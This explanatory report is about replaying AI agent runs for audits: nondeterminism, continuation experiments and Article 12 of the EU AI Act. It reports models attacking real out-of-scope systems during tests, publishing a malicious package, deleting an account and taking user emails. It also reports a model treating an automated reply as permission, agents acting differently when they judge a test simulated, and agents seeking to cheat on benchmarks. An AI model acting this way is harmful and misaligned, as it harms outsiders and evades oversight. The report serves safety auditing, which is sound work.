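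The context is the exact text the model received at a given step, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and anything the scaffold inserted. After compaction, the context no longer matches the transcript up to that point. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of its answers acknowledged the possibility just before the second compaction, but about 40% did just after it. An auditor who rebuilt the context from the full transcript could therefore get quite different answers from one who used the compacted version.

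The settings include how randomly the model chooses its words, how much it may reason, and when the run must stop. Limits on computing power matter too, because AISI found that raising them changes the capability a test measures. The record also needs every tool output in full, because a log viewer may have shortened the long ones.

Files and machine state are easy to overlook, but they can explain why a run went wrong. In one incident, an unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. In another, the Opus 4.6 checkpoint cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from doing so. Both models then looked elsewhere and attacked outsiders. If an auditor restarted either run with a working target,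 the model might stay within the exercise.

Current logging tools are not designed for replay. Wang and colleagues compare them on ten criteria, which cover where the tools observe the agent, what they record and how they capture it, but not whether someone could run the agent again. Most tools record inputs, outputs and execution context, fewer record reasoning or permissions, and coverage of exchanges between agents is patchy. A tool could meet the runtime metadata criterion, which covers times, token use and cost, without saving the sampling settings, and it could meet all ten criteria without keeping a copy of the agent's files.

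### Why a second run goes differently

A model writes one token at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. If "edit" has a probability of 70% and "delete" has 30%, two runs from the same context will choose different words 42% of the time. Saving the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, can help reproduce a run if the service lets users set it. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token, but that won't reproduce an original run that used random choices.

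Even at temperature zero, a model's replies to the same prompt can differ because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

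Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open-weight Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. The most common full reply appeared only 78 times.

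The researchers then changed the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. An auditor who relies on a company's public service can't make this change, because it has to be made on the server.

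Small differences add up over a long run. Suppose a run has 200 steps, and each step has a 0.99 probability of repeating if all the steps before it did. The probability that the whole run repeats is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134

or about 13%. Half of all attempts would have diverged by step 69. If each step repeated with a probability of 0.999, the whole run would repeat about 82% of the time. Over 1,880 steps, even that would give only about a 15% chance.

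Two runs can differ in their steps and still end the same way. Many differences are trivial, such as a changed word in a comment or two file listings in a different order. In Anthropic's incident with Claude Opus 4.7, the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target in four separate runs of the same task, and attacked it each time. An auditor who required identical steps would have concluded that the behaviour did not repeat, even though the attack, which was what mattered, happened in all four runs.

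The world outside the model also changes. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, so repeating the upload later would not recreate the original conditions. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account from the company's system and found accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Each run may therefore have changed what the next one encountered.

The date and response times can also affect an agent's reasoning. While trying to work out whether it was on the real internet, the unreleased research model considered whether the date, June 2026, was genuine. It also took a reply that arrived in 0.155 seconds as evidence of a simulation, which it considered too fast for a real connection. In another month or on a slower network, it would have had different clues.

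Retired models are a more basic problem. If the developer has deleted the model or refuses to run it, the auditor can still step through the log but can't carry out the other three kinds of replay.

### Continuing from the step where an agent stopped

In the transcript, the research model broke into several systems that it took for part of the exercise. At action 1,238, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. Someone stepping through the transcript could reasonably conclude that the model would stop once it realised a target was real.

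Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from that step and let it take up to ten further actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these continuations, which suggests that its recorded decision to back off was lucky. But ten actions is a short time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

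Editing the context gave more information about what the decision depended on.

| Change before the model continued | Continuations in which it backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Made the company's details look fictitious | 0% |
| Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Began its reasoning with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 100% |

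The neutral statement serves as a control. The model backed off 14% of the time after it, compared with 5.5% when nothing was changed, so inserting text may affect behaviour whatever the text means. The effect of telling the model that the company was real is therefore better measured from 14%, and it is still very large.

Continuations can also test whether a safeguard would have worked. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. An auditor with only the log could have guessed that a reminder would help, but not that its effect would fade so quickly.

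These results have limits. The model continues from a transcript in which it has already done harm, and it may keep doing harm partly for that reason. In the longer continuations, a Claude model invented the tool outputs, which may differ from what the real systems would have returned. AISI had the same problems when it continued the July run from an edited summary.

Replay doesn't reveal intent. In its first report on the incidents, on 30 July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later acknowledged that this claim was too strong to base only on what the models said they believed. In one continuation, Anthropic added a line saying that the server was a live host on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated place to upload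 it instead.

So the behaviour depended on that information, but the reason is less certain. The model may have been trying to avoid harming real people, or it may have treated the line as a sign that the upload no longer counted towards the task. Either would produce the same change. More continuations with carefully chosen edits could make one explanation more likely, but they would still record only behaviour, so the auditor would have to infer the motive.

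### What the Hugging Face investigators could not test

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the reasons an agent gave for joining in. But they could not query the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, so they couldn't change an agent's circumstances and see whether it would still join.

This matters for METR's explanation of the attack. METR concludes that the benchmark contributed because many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat and led them to the message board. The transcripts support this account well, but the direct test of this causal claim would be to run the same model on tasks it could solve and count how often it still looked for a way to cheat.

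Even with access to the model, experiments with changed circumstances might have fallen outside the agreed questions. Restoring a single agent would also have been difficult, because its next step could depend on a message that another agent had just posted. A realistic continuation would have needed the board as it stood at that moment and other agents to reply.

The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol and could in principle have used it to continue the research model's transcripts, but this would have tested Sol rather than the research model. Anthropic's experiments show how much the choice of substitute matters. At the step just before Anthropic's research model began attacking neighbouring systems, that model and Claude Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, while Claude Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 always held back. Anthropic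 warns that these were single steps that followed another model's actions, and that judging a model's own tendencies requires fresh runs.

### Fresh runs of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published fresh runs that tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. The tests ran in a simulation with the models' cyber classifiers switched off, and no live systems were at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

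The article doesn't give the number of runs. The percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each, although other totals are possible. With 48 independent runs per model, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 7%.

These figures estimate a tendency and do not reconstruct any past event. For example, an auditor can't use Sol's rate of 6.3% in a simulation to explain why one of its runs in AISI's July tests went wrong when the others did not. The auditor would need the transcript of that run and, ideally, continuations from the steps that led up to the actions.

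The rates also depend on the test conditions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reply of "no" might have produced a much lower rate. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a different reply would not have affected them. AISI also rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

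A different test reversed the order of the models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests and may count different things, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of which model is generally safer.

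AISI considers the models' awareness of the simulation the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely because it expects no real harm, or behave better because it suspects a test. Anthropic had a similar problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so in roughly 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

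### The costs of keeping a replayable record

Text takes up little storage space. A transcript of a million tokens is about four megabytes, and Anthropic was able to search roughly 481 million stored transcripts for further incidents. Machine state takes up far more. If an agent works on a machine with eight gigabytes of files and memory, saving all of it after each of 200 steps takes 1.6 terabytes, and 1,300 such runs take about 2,000 terabytes.

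Saving only what has changed since the last step would usually take much less storage than saving the whole machine at every step. Another option is to save the machine every 20 steps and rerun the recorded commands to reach the steps in between. That works for commands that only affect the agent's own machine, but not for messages to outside services.

A full record also keeps private data. Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the users in the company's system, 433 by its own count. If those addresses appear in the tool outputs, an exact record of the run contains a copy of the stolen data. Machine snapshots may also hold passwords and personal files. Removing obvious names may not be enough, because agents can piece together what remains. AISI ran an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent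 still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

Redaction can also spoil the replay. When Anthropic made the company's details look fictitious, its research model stopped backing off altogether. An auditor who replaced a real name with an invented one to protect the company could accidentally cause the same change. It is safer to keep the exact record under restricted access and publish a redacted copy for readers who only need to step through it.

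The most serious danger of a replay is that it can repeat live actions. Running Mythos 5's commands again with internet access would publish another malicious package, and the original one ran on 15 outside machines. Auditors have to cut the replay off from the internet and check that the block works, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Using recorded or simulated outputs avoids this danger but makes the replay less realistic.

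### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs but not replay. High-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, events that help the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market, and events that help the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

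Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Article 12 doesn't mention sampling settings or copies of a machine's state, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to run the system again.

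These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, Article 12 will probably not apply to most of the runs that safety auditors examine. The Act generally excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act would cover a coding agent already on sale, but Article 12 would apply only if the agent's intended use made it high-risk.
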